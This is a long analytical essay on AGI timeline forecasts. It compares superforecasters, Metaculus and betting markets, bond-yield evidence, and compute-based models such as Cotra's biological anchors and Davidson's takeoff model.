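The forecasters' knowledge of AI is a better explanation. Samotsvety's members had gone through a long report on AI risk section by section over several weeks and had spent a lot of time using the latest systems. The tournament's superforecasters had less expertise in AI, and some of their predictions about the growth of training computation soon proved wrong. But people who choose to spend weeks on AI risk may have started out believing that AI was important. Samotsvety warned that the members who joined the discussion may have been those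 who found the subject interesting. Their interest in AI could have made their forecasts better informed, more biased, or both.

The groups also reasoned differently. One tournament team reported that its members mostly split into two camps. Some projected from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while others took a long view, in which optimistic predictions about AI had failed for 75 years. Samotsvety had begun closer to the long view but was moving towards imagining year by year how AI would progress and what might interrupt it, such as a war over Taiwan.

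A simple form of the long view is Laplace's rule of succession, to which some of Samotsvety's members still gave weight. If something hasn't happened in n years of trying, the rule gives it a chance of

m / (n + m + 1)

of happening within the next m years. With 75 years of failure by 2022, AGI would get about 10% by 2030, 27% by 2050 and 51% by 2100. The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by each of those years that AGI exists, and the superforecasters' medians were 1%, 20.5% and 75%. They were far below the rule for 2030 and far above it for 2100. A long record of failure can't justify a figure as low as 1%, so they must also have been confident that the systems of 2022 were nowhere near AGI.

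### Whether forecasting skill carries over to AGI

Superforecasters have shown their accuracy on short-term questions. Samotsvety notes that its own record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that closed within 12 months. Nobody has been able to make a hundred forecasts of events decades away and learn from the results. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023), an essay that draws on the group's experience, calls even excellent forecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

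There are still reasons to listen to these forecasters. Forecasting well takes general habits, such as looking for comparable cases and revising when the evidence changes, and those habits are probably of some use when the subject is AI. Researchers at Epoch AI reviewed published timelines and rated Samotsvety's the best of those that relied on judgement. They could only assess its reasoning, though, because nobody could yet check the dates.

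The tournament provides a more direct test, because 38 of its questions have closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. But on four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. These four results are weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because a single unexpected jump in the quality of language models would have raised all of them.

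The institute also checked whether the people who did best on the short-term questions shared a view of the long-term risks, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The test covered risks by 2100, not AGI dates, so it doesn't prove that forecasting skill fails to carry over to timelines. But it does mean that a funder can't settle a disagreement about the distant future by siding with whoever was more accurate on short-term questions.

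Forecasts have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts had. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a forecasting anomaly. He writes that AI forecasting systems now match the best people on ordinary questions, but that both they and human superforecasters underestimate AI every year. One miss he cites is their summer 2026 forecast of a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by the end of the year. He adds that some experts don't think there is anything to explain.

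One possible cause is that success at ordinary forecasting depends partly on expecting little to change. In the tournament, a simple rule that predicted no change beat the typical individual forecaster, as did a rule that extended the existing trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Expecting stability works for most elections and wars, but it would produce this kind of error in a field that changes quickly. If this is the cause, the bias should be worst where trends are steepest. It might matter less for a milestone like LEAP's, which also depends on prices, commercial release and the desk jobs that are hardest to automate.

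The superforecasters' middle date for advanced AI was 38 years away in 2022 and 21 years away in LEAP's Wave 8, for what looks like a harder milestone. Different people made the two forecasts, and the newer one assumes that AGI comes this century. Forecasters who have accounted for everything they know shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expected to move their date earlier, they could move it now. One large revision could simply reflect surprising news, but together with the repeated underestimates, it is some reason to think that LEAP's dates are more likely to be too late than too early, though it offers no good way to estimate by how many years.

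## Prediction platforms, betting markets and interest rates

LEAP last asked its experts for an AGI date in spring 2026. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can publish forecasts and earn points for accuracy, can update theirs at any time. Their combined median for "general AI" moved from early 2033 in June 2026 to 15 April 2030 in the latest reading, taken after 10 November. Betting markets, where people bet real or play money, also produce continuously updated forecasts. Some economists think that long-term interest rates reveal what bond investors expect about AGI.

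### How Metaculus combines forecasts

For a question about a date, each forecaster draws a probability curve with sliders. Metaculus keeps everyone's latest curve, numbers the curves from oldest to newest, and averages them with weights that favour the newer ones. The weight of curve number n is proportional to

e^√n

and the site displays the median and quartiles of the averaged curve.

This formula strongly favours recent forecasts. If 1,900 people have active forecasts, the newest 60 or so carry half of the total weight. By default a forecast expires after 10% of a question's lifetime, but the main AGI question opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199, so a forecast on it can stay active for almost 18 years. Old forecasts therefore remain in the average but have almost no effect on it.

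Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that the platform's forecasters compete for leaderboard places, medals and some tournament prizes, and don't buy shares or stake money as they would in a betting market. Their combined forecast beat more than 99% of entrants in the blog Astral Codex Ten's 2023 forecasting contest, and Metaculus reports that it outperformed real-money markets on the 2022 US midterm elections. Those questions closed within about a year, though, so this record, like that of the superforecasters, doesn't cover long-range forecasts.

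Points are also a weak incentive on a question this long. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site averages a person's score over the whole period until the scheduled closing date, and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. Suppose someone started forecasting in February 2025 and a system meets the conditions in April 2030. Her forecasts would cover about five of the question's 179 years, so she would receive about 3% of what the same accuracy would earn on a question lasting only those five years. An honest forecast would still give her the best expected score, but she would gain very little by working hard on it.

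### What counts as general AI

People who quote a Metaculus date for AGI usually mean the question that Barnett (2020) posed in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* A single system has to meet four conditions, which the play-money betting site Manifold reproduces in full:

- It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it.
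- Given suitable hardware and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or does something equivalent.
- It scores at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that ranges from law to physics, and at least 90% on average.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt.

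The system must be unified rather than a bundle of specialised programs. It should be able to explain its test answers, for example, or report on its progress with the car. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, when its developers credibly state that it could meet the conditions, or when a majority of a three-person committee (Barnett and two AI experts) decides that a system meets them.

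The model car condition matters because it is the only one that requires a robot. An AI that could do every desk job would not count until it could also direct robot hands to assemble the car. For someone who cares about cognitive work, the Metaculus date may therefore be too late. It may also be too early, since none of the conditions requires a system to run a project for months, and a system could meet all four without being able to replace most office workers. Some forecasters probably read the title and forecast their own idea of AGI rather than these conditions.

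Metaculus has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, which leaves out the car task. A system must pass a less demanding, text-based Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns in a set of trick sentences, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) from images of the pages, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. At a reading taken between July and October 2026, the median was September 2027 for the weak question and November 2030 for the main one.

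In the same reading, forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI. That implies a date of about January 2030, ten months before the forecast for general AI. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with 1,900 for the main one. Still, the most natural explanations for this order are that forecasters expect robotics to lag behind thinking, or that different people have different ideas of AGI in mind.

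### From fifty years to under four

80,000 Hours reports that the median forecast on the main question was about 50 years away in 2020. The question only opened that August, so this figure reflects a few months of early forecasts and is less informative than the readings since 2025.

| Date of reading | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
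| October 2025 | – | October 2033 | – |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | – |
| June 2026 | March 2029 | February 2033 | June 2041 |
| Between July and October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |
| After 10 November 2026 | – | April 2030 | – |

The latest Metaculus median, from November 2026, is the same month as the February 2025 median, but that date is now about three and a half years away instead of five. In between, forecasters moved the median three and a half years later and then moved it back. Comparing only the June and November 2026 readings would therefore make timelines appear to be collapsing.

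New forecasters may explain part of the swing. The number of participants rose from 1,499 in February 2025 to about 1,800 in October, and the weighting formula gives the newest 300 of 1,800 forecasts about 98% of the weight. Some of those came from earlier participants who had updated their forecasts, but the move to 2033 could have happened without many people changing their minds.

The return to 2030 is easier to connect with news. In June 2026 the Metaculus median was still February 2033, barely changed in eight months, and most of the shift came in the months that followed. The forecast on the weak question also moved, from June 2028 to September 2027. The Metaculus page now lists the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues among the factors that participants consider important. Participants are sensible to consider it, but this means that Metaculus partly reflects longtermists' own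 forecasts and can't serve as an independent check on them.

### Play money and real money

Manifold's copy of the main question resolves on the same criteria, and in April 2026 it gave an expected date of 2036, three years later than the Metaculus median at the time. The two groups may not disagree, because an expected date is an average, and a long tail of late dates pulls the average later than the median. The market was also tiny, with 23 people having traded about 12,000 units of play money, 12 times what Manifold offers each new user.

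A larger Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, had looser wording. It would resolve YES if, looking back, weak AGI had been achieved "and is agreed upon by industry experts". When the market opened, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025. In March 2025, after 41,000 units of trading, the price implied a 29% chance. One trader was betting against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. Another user declined to bet because they considered industry experts biased. Metaculus forecasters were still predicting dates for the weakly general AI question well into 2026, so the deadline passed without a system that met the Metaculus conditions.

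People trade with real money on Kalshi and Polymarket. A contract typically pays $1 if a stated event happens by a deadline, so a price of 30 cents implies roughly a 30% chance. Real money gives traders a reason to be accurate, but it also makes disputes expensive, which favours events that are easy to verify. For AGI, the obvious candidate is an announcement by an AI company, which is a poor substitute for the milestone because a company might declare AGI early for publicity or keep quiet to avoid regulators. Before using any such price, a reader should check who decides the outcome and on what evidence.

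### Why distant prices mislead

The first problem is that a bet ties up money. Suppose every trader thinks there is a 5% chance of AGI within three years, and savings accounts pay 4% a year. A contract that pays $1 if AGI does *not* arrive is worth

0.95 / 1.04³ ≈ $0.845

today. Nobody will pay more than that to bet against AGI, so nobody has a reason to push the price of the opposite contract below about 15 cents. A reader could see "15%" in a market where every trader believes 5%. The gap widens with the length of the bet, and an exchange can narrow it by paying interest on stakes.

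Money may also be worth less after AGI. If AGI kills everyone, the winners can't collect, and if it makes everyone rich, an extra dollar hardly matters. Let p be a trader's probability of AGI by the deadline, and m the value of a dollar to her after AGI as a fraction of its value without AGI. Ignoring interest, the price at which she is indifferent between the two sides is

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

If p is 50% and m is one half, this comes to 33%. This bias lowers prices, but locked-up money tends to raise the price of unlikely events, so it is hard to tell even whether a given price is too high or too low.

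Correcting these errors takes traders with enough money to move the price, and distant AGI questions attract few of them. An extreme case is Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, which closes in the year 3000. Seven people had traded 77 units of play money, less than a tenth of a new user's allowance, and put the chance of yes at 76%. They may well be right, but their estimate deserves no more weight than a few people's casual opinion.

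Some dashboards pool several of these sources into one AGI date. A dashboard that gave equal weight to the medians of the two Metaculus questions in the July to October reading would have shown April 2029, the midpoint of September 2027 and November 2030, which isn't anyone's forecast of either event. Pooling works when sources estimate the same thing and make different mistakes. Metaculus and Manifold users answer questions with different conditions, read each other's numbers, and follow the same news, so an average of their dates looks more reliable than it is. Equal weighting also gives 23 play-money traders as much influence as 1,900 forecasters. Readers are better off using one question whose conditions they have read than a pooled date.

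### Interest rates as a forecast

The bond market is far larger than any prediction platform or betting market, and its investors have strong reasons to think about the next 30 years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that real (after-inflation) interest rates would be much higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be either far richer or dead in ten years, and when people save less, borrowers must offer higher interest rates.

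The argument rests on a standard result called the Ramsey rule. Consider a household deciding whether to consume a little less this year and lend the difference at a real rate r. The sacrifice costs u′(C₀), the value of a little extra consumption when the household already consumes C₀. Next year the household gets back 1 + r for each unit it lent, at a time when extra consumption is worth u′(C₁). It discounts this by its rate of impatience ρ, and by the chance δ that everyone dies in the meantime. It will keep adjusting its savings until the cost and the benefit are equal:

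u′(C₀) = e^(−ρ) · (1 − δ) · (1 + r) · u′(C₁)

Extra consumption matters less to richer people. Economists usually write u′(C) = C^(−1/σ), where a high σ means that people don't much mind their consumption changing from year to year. If consumption grows at rate g, taking logarithms gives approximately

r = ρ + g/σ + δ

so the real rate equals time preference, plus a multiple of expected growth, plus the annual risk of extinction.

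Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. With 1% growth per person and no extinction risk, the real rate is 2%, which was close to actual rates in rich countries when they wrote. They define a good outcome from transformative AI as growth above 30% a year, and at 30% the rule gives a real rate of 31%. They prefer bonds to shares as an indicator because AI could push share prices either way. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates reduce what those profits are worth today, and extinction would wipe them out.

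In the essay that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low, and concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly wrong about it.

### How much a 30-year yield should rise

A rate of 31% would apply once the boom was under way and everyone knew it would last. A bond yield today averages the rates investors expect over all the years until the bond matures, and it reflects their doubts about whether the boom will come.

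Take a bond that pays one unit of consumption in 30 years, and suppose the real rate is 2% until year 10 and 31% afterwards. If investors are certain of this, the average yield is about 21%. If they see a 50% chance of it and a 50% chance that nothing changes, the bond's price is

0.5 × e^(−0.6) + 0.5 × e^(−6.4) ≈ 0.275

which corresponds to a yield of only 4.3%. The bond is worth almost nothing to people in the boom, so the ordinary future determines nearly all of its price. Replacing the boom with extinction in year 10 gives the same answer.

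The boom might also be smaller. In the July to October reading, Metaculus forecasters expected world growth of 7.4% a year five years after AGI, though only 35 people had answered. At that growth rate, the real rate after AGI would be about 8.4%, and a 50% chance of AGI in year 10 would give a 30-year yield of about 3.5%. By this calculation, an investor who takes AGI quite seriously would demand perhaps 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more yield than one who ignores it.

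That is a large difference for bond investors, but other things can cause one that size. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that one Federal Reserve governor has argued that higher tariffs and other fiscal policies are pushing the underlying real rate down. Federal Reserve policymakers have also debated how AI will affect it. A Reuters column in spring 2026 suggested that long-term bond markets might at last be reacting to AI spending. It cited a Barclays study forecasting that higher productivity and heavy investment would raise real rates. But companies borrowing to build data centres would push rates up even if no investor expected AGI. Low long-term rates are evidence against a confident belief in explosive growth soon, but much weaker evidence against a 50% chance of AGI by 2035.

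### Does growth raise interest rates?

Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and expected growth using inflation-linked bonds, which show the real rate directly, and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. Real rates were higher where and when forecasters expected more growth, and higher ten-year rates tended to precede faster growth over the following decade. Some earlier studies, mostly using shorter-term rates or cruder estimates of expected inflation, had found little or no such relationship. The evidence supports the link at ordinary growth rates, but forecasters did not expect growth near 30% in any of the countries studied.

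The Ramsey rule depends on growth making extra consumption less valuable, which may not always happen. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. People are soon satisfied by more of the same goods, but new goods might keep extra consumption valuable. Chow and colleagues accept the point, citing work by the economist Philip Trammell. If AI leads to medicines that add decades of healthy life, people might want to save as much as possible now to afford them. The same could happen if people care mainly about how their consumption compares with their neighbours'. Neither case weakens the extinction part of the argument.

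Uncertainty can also lower rates. If AI might make some people rich and leave others without work, cautious people will save more, especially when the gains go to a minority. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which AI automates most human labour and annual growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6 to more than 20 percentage points. Maresca (2025) concludes instead that interest rates could rise well before any breakthrough, because households will compete to accumulate wealth if it determines who benefits from transformative AI. Since serious models disagree about the direction of the effect, low rates alone can't settle the question.

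### Could traders correct the price?

If the theory is right and yields are too low, the obvious objection is that few bond traders believe in short timelines, so bond prices contain little information about AGI. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not showing up in interest rates. The usual reply is that ordinary households don't need to understand AI, because a few well-funded traders who do can profit from everyone else's mistake until prices correct.

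The trade is risky. A believer in short timelines could sell borrowed 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a 2% yield and plan to buy them back more cheaply. If other investors came to agree with her and the yield rose to 4.3%, the bonds would lose half their value and she would profit. If yields fell by one percentage point first, perhaps because of a recession, the bonds would gain about 35%, and her lenders might demand more collateral than she had. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage. She could profit before AGI arrives, which answers the complaint that money is useless after extinction, but only if other investors change their minds while she can still afford to hold the position.

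This objection can explain a modest error in yields, which is all that even odds of AGI would imply. It would not easily explain yields that failed to reflect a near-certainty of explosive growth. The idea that bond traders haven't heard of AGI was also more plausible in 2023 than it is now.

### How yields react to new models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks for direct evidence that bond investors respond to AI news. The July 2026 version examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell.

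To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured how often yields moved as much around those. After they corrected for testing many kinds of bond, the result was statistically significant for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.039), but not for a window of 30 days (p = 0.132). A second method, which shifts the whole series of yields in time, gave weaker results (p = 0.080 and 0.150). Because 16 of the 30 release dates were in 2025, many windows overlap, and they had to use a regression to separate one release from the next.

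They also used the main Metaculus question to sort the releases. The median moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, suggesting good news about the speed of AI progress, and later around the time of 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group, and the fall was statistically significant only for that group. Removing any one, two or three releases didn't eliminate the pattern. Bond investors therefore seem to respond to something that Metaculus forecasters also notice.

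But yields moved in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues' argument implies. In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure would add up to 1.5 points of annual growth, most of what a rich country normally achieves. The second would add up to almost 3 points, so investors would have to have started with at least a 3% annual chance of extinction or an end to scarcity. Investors could have revised their views upwards between releases, but these totals make the simplest model doubtful.

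Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. Good news about AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares and away from those whose saving sets the price of safe bonds. It may enrich people who save a large share of their income, or improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. They can't distinguish between these explanations with their data, but any of them would allow yields to fall while investors expected faster growth. They also summarise a follow-up by Björkegren, which found, puzzlingly, that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

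If good news about AI can lower yields, a low yield does not imply that investors expect AGI to be far away. Inferring a timeline from a yield would require knowing which of these mechanisms dominates, how much growth investors expect from AGI, and who they think will receive the gains.

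## Models based on the computing power AGI might need

Compute models predict when AGI or transformative AI will arrive by estimating when a developer could afford the computation to train it. The best-known example is the "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She shared it in September 2020 with a post called *Draft report on AI timelines*, which described her estimates as "very much in flux". Her median was about 2050. A later model based on hers, with newer figures for the growth of computation and the efficiency of algorithms, gives about 2030.

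The unit in these models is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. GPT-3, the most advanced language model when Cotra published, took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train.

### Cotra's rule

Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI system that would count as transformative AI if many copies of it ran at once. Let R be the FLOP needed to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, and let C(t) be the largest training run that a developer could afford in year t. Then

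P(transformative AI by year t) = P(R ≤ C(t))

R is a fixed number, but nobody knows it, so Cotra gave it a probability distribution. C(t) grows over time, because

C(t) = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar × efficiency of algorithms relative to 2020

The last factor counts better algorithms as extra computation. If 2030 algorithms need a tenth of the FLOP that 2020 algorithms needed for the same result, each FLOP in 2030 counts as ten. Forecasters call the adjusted total "effective compute".

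To estimate the distribution of R, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to produce that brain. She weighed six answers, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains step by step.

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
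| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animals with neurons have ever performed | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

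The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

Some inputs to these estimates could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), which summarizes Cotra's report and the debate around it, estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A brain has around 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on about one signal a second, which takes perhaps one FLOP. Growing up takes about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain performs some 10²⁴ FLOP by adulthood, only about ten times as many as GPT-3's training run. Cotra doubted that engineers would match the brain's efficiency at learning, so her median for the lifetime anchor was higher, at 10²⁸ FLOP. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by about 10²⁰ animals, nearly all of them tiny worms, and by 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal, which gives about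 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The three "horizon" anchors carry 65% of the weight. Cotra assumed that AI would need ten times the brain's processing power, which in a neural network of the usual design implies about 10¹⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. She then used scaling laws, the regular patterns in how networks improve with size and data, to estimate how many training examples such a network would need. The cost of each example depends on the horizon, which is how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. In Alexander's rounded version,

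training FLOP ≈ 10³⁰ × H

where H is the horizon in seconds. If a system can learn to write a book by learning to write good sentences, H is short. If it can learn to run a company only by running companies, H might be ten years. The middle of Cotra's medium range is about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, which gives the 3 × 10³⁴ in the table. She considered H the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

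### From the requirement to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Cotra assumed this price would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computation required every two to three years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

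A rough calculation for 2050 shows how these assumptions combine. If the American economy grew by 3% a year, 1% of GDP would be about $500 billion. After twelve halvings of the price, each dollar would buy 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and after twelve halvings of the requirement, each FLOP would count as about 4,100. The product is roughly 8 × 10³⁵, enough to meet a requirement in the middle of the medium-horizon range but not one in the middle of the long-horizon range, so the chance is near one half. Cotra's full model gave 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052 that she rounded to 2050.

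She expected the model to be too optimistic about the next few years, because regulation or a shortage of something other than computation could hold AI back, and too pessimistic about the distant future, because researchers would probably have found methods that needed less computation by then.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), she moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The main reason was that she now thought AI able to do most AI research would be enough, whereas before she had pictured AI that could do almost any remote job. She thought AI that could do this research could quickly help to build the rest, and might need only a short horizon. She also found that she had underestimated how much computing power a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, which equals about two and a half years of progress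 at her growth rates.

Cotra's revised probability curve rises 15 percentage points between 2036 and 2040 but only 10 in the following decade. Readers objected that the slowdown was too abrupt. Cotra replied that her numbers would probably shift if she thought about them more, but she defended the curve's general shape. In a compute model, the probability rises fastest when spending is rising fastest, and companies can't keep multiplying their spending for decades.

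### An example with current growth rates

Suppose that transformative AI needs 10³⁰ FLOP with today's algorithms and that the largest training run so far used 5 × 10²⁶. The requirement is 2,000 times larger. If higher spending and better hardware quadruple the FLOP in the largest run each year, and better algorithms triple what each FLOP achieves, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. The wait is then

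log(2000) / log(12) ≈ 3.1 years

These growth rates are close to those Epoch AI has measured. Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) uses Epoch AI's figures of a four- to fivefold annual increase in FLOP and a threefold gain from algorithms. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), also using Epoch AI's figures, puts growth in FLOP at 3.6-fold and the gain from algorithms at 3.0-fold, for a combined factor of 10.7. With any of these figures, the wait is between 2.8 and 3.2 years. Starting from a largest run of 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁶ shortens it by about three months.

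The computing requirement matters much more. The last column below uses growth of 2.5 times a year, the rate Cotra's assumptions imply after 2025.

| FLOP required, with today's algorithms | Wait at 12 times a year | Wait at 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 1.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 10³⁰ | 3.1 years | 8.3 years |
| 10³² | 4.9 years | 13.3 years |
| 10³⁴ | 6.8 years | 18.3 years |
| 10³⁶ | 8.6 years | 23.4 years |

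Multiplying the computing requirement by ten delays the estimated date by 11 months at the faster growth rate and by two and a half years at the slower one. Faster growth therefore brings the date closer and also reduces how far an error in the requirement shifts it.

If the requirement is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between 10²⁷ and 10³³ FLOP, the model gives a probability for each year instead of a single date. With twelvefold annual growth, a developer could afford about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP after one year, 9 × 10²⁹ after three and 10³² after five. The chance of transformative AI by those points would be 13%, 49% and 85%.

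Cotra's figures assume the algorithms of 2020, so they need to be adjusted for progress since then. If algorithms have improved threefold in each of the six years since, they are now 729 times as efficient, and her medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10³⁴ falls to about 4 × 10³¹. At twelvefold growth a year, a developer could afford that much computing power in about four and a half years.

Crox estimates that companies can sustain this pace of growth only until around 2030. To keep it up after that, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training, and about as much again to offer the systems to customers. If spending stopped growing and only hardware and algorithms improved at their present rates, effective compute would grow four- or fivefold a year, and each further factor of ten would take about a year and a half. The longer waits in the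 middle column are therefore too short, unless AI speeds up the research.

### Davidson's model of AI that speeds up research

Cotra projected that hardware and algorithms would improve at the same pace whatever AI could do. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, made progress depend on how much people invest in research and how much of that research AI can do. In this model, AI automates more tasks as effective compute grows. This speeds up research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster.

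Davidson kept Cotra's distribution for the training requirement, but his median for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gives for her model. Automated research explains only part of the difference, because he also allowed for higher spending on the largest training run and for the possibility that developers could make up for a weaker system by using enormous amounts of computation to run it.

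He mainly asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that adapting a workplace to the AI would be profitable and take less than a year. He guessed that full automation would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% level, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. If human investment alone drove progress, effective compute would grow about 10,000-fold in eight years. A more careful calculation with additional bottlenecks gave 12 years, and including AI's help with research cut this to five. When he ran the model many times with varied inputs, the median was about three years, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

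The feedback from AI speeding up AI research has little effect until AI can do a substantial share of the research, so it shortens the final period before AGI much more than the time leading up to it. Cotra's analysis of November 2026 and a later toy model by Davidson both start from how much AI already speeds up AI research.

Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth rates and a lower training requirement. The growth rates alone moved the date of full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034, the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. The 2040 starting date presumably came from the model's single best-guess run, since Davidson's median was 2043. After allowing for slower growth in spending and in the supply of researchers, Crox settled on an average of 2030, with an aggressive scenario in 2026 and a conservative one in 2035. The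 aggressive scenario has failed, since 2026 is almost over and AI is far from automating the whole economy.

The lower requirement is the weaker of the two changes. Crox guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's best guess was that going from 1% to 100% automation takes a millionfold increase in effective compute, so Crox extrapolated from the size of those systems and got 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶. Observing real AI is an improvement on comparing it with the brain. But Davidson assumed that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. A system that can do 2.5% of AI research can probably do a smaller share of all cognitive work, in which case the true requirement is higher and AGI would arrive later.

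### Epoch AI's direct approach and GATE

Epoch AI's "direct approach" estimates the requirement from scaling laws rather than from brains. These laws describe how a language model's errors in predicting text shrink as training computation grows. The modeller uses them to estimate how much computation it would take before a reader could no longer tell the model's writing from a person's, even over a passage as long as a scientific paper. An AI that can produce convincing papers can presumably do much of the thinking behind them. The scaling laws come from measurements, but the modeller still has to choose the passage length, which affects the estimate in much the same way as Cotra's horizon.

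GATE, a later Epoch AI model, has more in common with Davidson's. It connects investment in computation to automation and economic growth, so that people invest more when they expect AI to earn more. The model therefore calculates spending instead of using a trend the modeller supplies, but the modeller must still assume how much effective compute full automation would take.

### Yudkowsky's attack on biological anchors

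Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, rejected Cotra's whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue between himself, Open Philanthropy and earlier forecasters. One of those forecasters, the roboticist Hans Moravec, estimated in 1988 that the brain's computing power was about 10¹³ operations per second and predicted human-level AI by 2010. Computers became that powerful roughly on schedule, but human-level AI didn't arrive.

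Yudkowsky argued that knowing how much of a resource one process uses is almost no help in predicting how much a very different process will use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He thought they use computation just as differently.

He also denied that new ideas simply reduce the computation old methods need at a steady rate. If better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, the techniques of 2006 should reproduce any AI achievement of 2021 with about 50 times as much computation. In 2006, however, researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. Yudkowsky expected AGI to come from some method that Cotra's calculation didn't describe. Since knowledge accumulates, he thought the new method would probably need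 less computation than she estimated, so her date was too late.

Alexander's 2022 post collects several replies. Carl Shulman, a researcher who also influenced Davidson's model, argued that people tend to discover better algorithms once they have enough computation to experiment with, so hardware is a reasonable guide to overall progress. Paul Christiano offered evidence from chess. With modern algorithms, a program could have won the 1995 computer championship using a fiftieth of the computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of well over 1,000. But no realistic amount of hardware would have made the 1995 program as good as a 2015 one. A fixed exchange rate between ideas and computation seems to work over short periods but break down over long ones, which is a serious problem for a 30-year forecast and a smaller one for a five-year forecast.

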